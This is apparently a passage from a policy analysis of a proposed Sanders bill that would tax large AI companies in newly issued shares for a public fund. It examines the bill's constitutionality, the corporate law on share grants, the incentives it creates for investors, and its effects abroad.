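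The bill avoids this by calling the levy an excise, a kind of indirect tax, on "systemically important AI activity". Precedent gives that label some support. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, even though the amount depended on their income. *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered*, by John Brooks and David Gamage, finds that courts have read "excise" broadly and "direct tax" narrowly when a tax could be either. Independence Institute's *Moore v. United States and the Uncertainty About “Direct” and “Indirect” Taxes* recounts that some early justices thought only head taxes and land taxes were direct.

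But the amount a company owes hardly depends on how much AI business it does. A company with $201 million in AI receipts and one with $60 billion would both give up half their stock. The levy therefore looks like a tax on a company's value, triggered by its AI sales. In a column excerpted on TaxProf Blog (2026), Avi-Yonah argues that wealth taxes are direct taxes and therefore unconstitutional unless Congress apportions them. David Schizer and Steven Calabresi reach the same conclusion from the Constitution's original meaning in a 2025 article, also excerpted there. If a court regarded Sanders's levy as a wealth tax on companies, the levy would be unconstitutional under their reasoning.

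*Moore* doesn't settle the matter. Charles and Kathleen Moore owed $14,729 on the undistributed profits of an Indian company in which they held shares. The court upheld the tax because the company had earned the income, and declined to rule on taxes on wealth or on rising asset prices. Four of the nine justices thought that income must be "realised", for instance through a sale or a dividend, before Congress can tax it without apportionment. Sanders does not present his levy as an income tax, so that dispute matters less here. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made a more relevant suggestion, that the Moores' tax might also be valid as an excise on a way of doing business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization”* (2024).

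The bill's later charges, which are due whenever a company issues more shares, are easier to defend as excises because issuing shares is a transaction. In 1904 the Supreme Court upheld a small stamp tax on share sales on similar grounds.

### Singling out a few companies

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish identifiable people without a trial. ByteDance made this argument against the 2024 law and lost too, even though the law named it. Sanders's tax applies to any company with enough AI receipts, including chip makers and data-centre landlords, so it should be safer from this challenge. But in his findings he accuses "a small number of oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" other people's work, and the companies' lawyers would quote this as evidence that Congress meant to punish them. Sanders could delete those words without changing how the tax works.

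Courts usually let Congress tax industries differently if it has a rational reason, but they are stricter about taxes on speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so a few large newspapers paid nearly all of it. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that the right to free expression covers designing AI systems. If courts agreed, AI companies could argue that the $200 million threshold resembles Minnesota's exemption, and that public directors might influence what models write. The best reply is again that the tax is broad, since it also covers robot factories.

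### Shares given voluntarily

A company that gives shares voluntarily has no takings claim. Somin thinks stakes obtained through regulatory pressure or subsidies are also open to legal challenge, but less clearly unlawful than confiscation. Sanders has little interest in voluntary contributions. According to The Next Web (2026), he told Sam Altman that an offer of 5% of profits was a way of buying off the public.

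#### What directors may give away

Delaware lets companies donate for the public good, but shareholders can challenge an unreasonable gift. In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware judge used the federal limit on tax-deductible company gifts as a guide. That limit was then 5% of a year's taxable income, whereas OpenAI proposed giving 5% of the whole company.

Directors could instead defend the transfer as a business decision that earned goodwill. Intel received $8.9 billion for its shares, and a shareholder sued its directors anyway. Directors whose company received no money would have to identify some other benefit. If they named lenient regulation, they would support Bearer-Friend and Polcz's charge that such deals are a form of corruption.

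OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom than Alphabet or Meta to give shares to the government because they are public benefit corporations. But if OpenAI gave the government a 5% stake by issuing new shares, every existing holder would lose a twentieth of its stake. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, would lose about $11 billion at the $852 billion valuation, and the attorneys general who oversee it could object.

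A board can usually issue shares without a shareholder vote if the charter already authorises enough of them. Nasdaq requires a vote before a listed company privately issues 20% or more of its stock below the market price, so this rule would not stop Anthropic's board from giving away 5%. Founders who donate their own shares avoid most of these problems.

#### Whether the government may keep them

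An existing law lets the Treasury accept shares as a gift to reduce the national debt, but only if it sells them. Other laws let departments accept gifts that help with their own work, and an administration might interpret one broadly enough to cover a block of OpenAI stock. The administration still could not pay the dividends to households, because no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress appropriates it.

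Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says that a sovereign wealth fund "cannot be created by executive order" (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). He and Huddleston add that the administration acquired its existing stakes without clear government-wide authority. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that a later administration could undo a stake that rests only on a contract. A lasting public fund therefore needs legislation from Congress, even if every company is willing to take part.

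### What the bill's own clauses answer

Sanders's drafters anticipated several practical objections.

| Objection | The bill's answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what a private company is worth | One new share for each old one, so the tax needs no valuation | The annual payout does need one |
| A charter or a shareholder vote could block the new shares | The company must issue them anyway | The takings claim |
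| A company could buy back shares to reduce what it owes | Repurchased shares still count | Little |
| A company could divide its sales among subsidiaries | Affiliates' receipts count together | Separately owned companies |
| A company could move abroad | Many relocated companies count as American | New companies founded elsewhere |
| Google's AI is part of its other businesses | It must separate them within 90 days | Whether it can |

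The online magazine Reboot likewise argues that a company can issue equity without knowing what the equity is worth. To calculate the payout, the Treasury would use a recent transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method. Half of OpenAI is worth $426 billion at its last completed valuation and $625 billion at the one it is now seeking. The 5% payout would therefore be about $21 billion or $31 billion, depending on which valuation the Treasury used.

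The bill also counts only stock as equity in a corporation, so a company could avoid issuing matching shares by offering investors a contractual share of its revenue, as OpenAI already does with Microsoft. The Treasury could try to close this gap by regulation.

#### Ninety days

AT&T needed about two years to separate its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so. Google would have to divide data centres, staff and contracts in three months. *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, objects that integrated companies often coordinate better and at lower cost, an advantage that separation would sacrifice.

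The clauses on timing also conflict. One imposes no tax until the separation is complete, while another taxes the new company at the deadline, even if that company does not exist yet. Google would therefore have a reason to delay the separation. A two-year deadline would be more realistic, but the public would have no votes in the meantime.

### The investor's arithmetic

Suppose an investor owns 10 of the 100 shares in a robotics company worth $4 billion, a stake of $400 million. The company has AI receipts of $190 million. Once receipts pass $200 million, the company issues 100 shares to the public fund, and the investor's ten shares become 5% of the company, worth $200 million. The company would have to double in value, to $8 billion, for the investor to recover the loss. If growing past the threshold would add less than $4 billion in value, the owners do better by keeping receipts just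 below it.

An investor who sees this coming will demand better odds. Suppose a start-up succeeds with probability *p*, in which case a stake is worth *G* times its purchase price before dilution, and is otherwise worth nothing. The investor breaks even when

*pG* = 1 without the tax, and *pG*/2 = 1 with it.

If *G* is 5, the necessary chance of success rises from 20% to 40%. Founders could make up for this by selling shares at half the price, but they would then give up twice as much of the company for the same money.

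Because the tax also applies to future companies and future shares, it can't be defended the way economists sometimes defend a one-time tax on existing wealth, on the grounds that nobody can undo an investment already made. Once a company crosses the threshold, the fund owns half of any value that new money adds. Raising $100 million by selling shares must therefore add at least $200 million to the company's value before its existing private shareholders gain. Borrowing triggers no matching shares, so companies would probably borrow more, which would make them more fragile in a crash.

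Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax set by law is at least predictable, unlike the sudden government order that took Anthropic's Fable model offline in June. The comparison is fair, although a later Congress could impose a second "one-time" tax.

The leading labs could not stay below the $200 million threshold. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in little more than a day. The incentive to stay small would mostly affect companies that might one day challenge the leaders. Congress could weaken that incentive by raising the public's share gradually, say from nothing at $200 million in receipts to 50% at $20 billion.

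### Beyond American borders

Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. The bill's rules would stop many relocations that happen only on paper, but they exempt a foreign parent with substantial business in its home country. Researchers can also leave and found their next company in London. Read literally, the tax covers "any corporation" with enough AI receipts, so a London lab or Taiwan's TSMC would owe half its shares too. An American court has no practical way to make a British company issue stock. Reboot suggests basing such a tax on sales in the United States, which would at least let the government threaten a company's access to American customers.

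American shareholders cannot vote at the Chinese lab Moonshot, and no shareholder vote can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The United States can restrict chip sales to Chinese labs or bar federal contractors from using their models, but these are conduct rules that it can adopt without owning a stake in any company.

How much Chinese competition matters depends on the purpose of the remedy. It is no obstacle to taking votes away from an American founder. It is more of a problem for a fund meant to share AI profits, because free models limit what American companies can charge. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, a delay at every American lab works only until a foreign lab catches up.

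R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts the end of American technological leadership. That seems exaggerated, since issuing shares would not take any cash, chips or staff from the labs. The harm would come later, if new capital became more expensive or public directors delayed decisions while Chinese labs kept working.

Allied countries would receive no dividends or votes, though their citizens' writing also went into the models and their workers face the same competition from AI. Some of their investors would lose money. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, has invested in Anthropic, and a trade agreement between Singapore and the United States requires compensation for expropriation. GIC might demand payment for what the American fund took, although such agreements usually give governments more freedom to tax.

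Allies already depend on models that Washington can restrict through export controls. If a president also controlled half the votes at each lab, allies would have fewer independent companies to deal with. Conduct rules give allies more influence, because a government can set conditions for selling in its own market, as the EU does, without owning shares.
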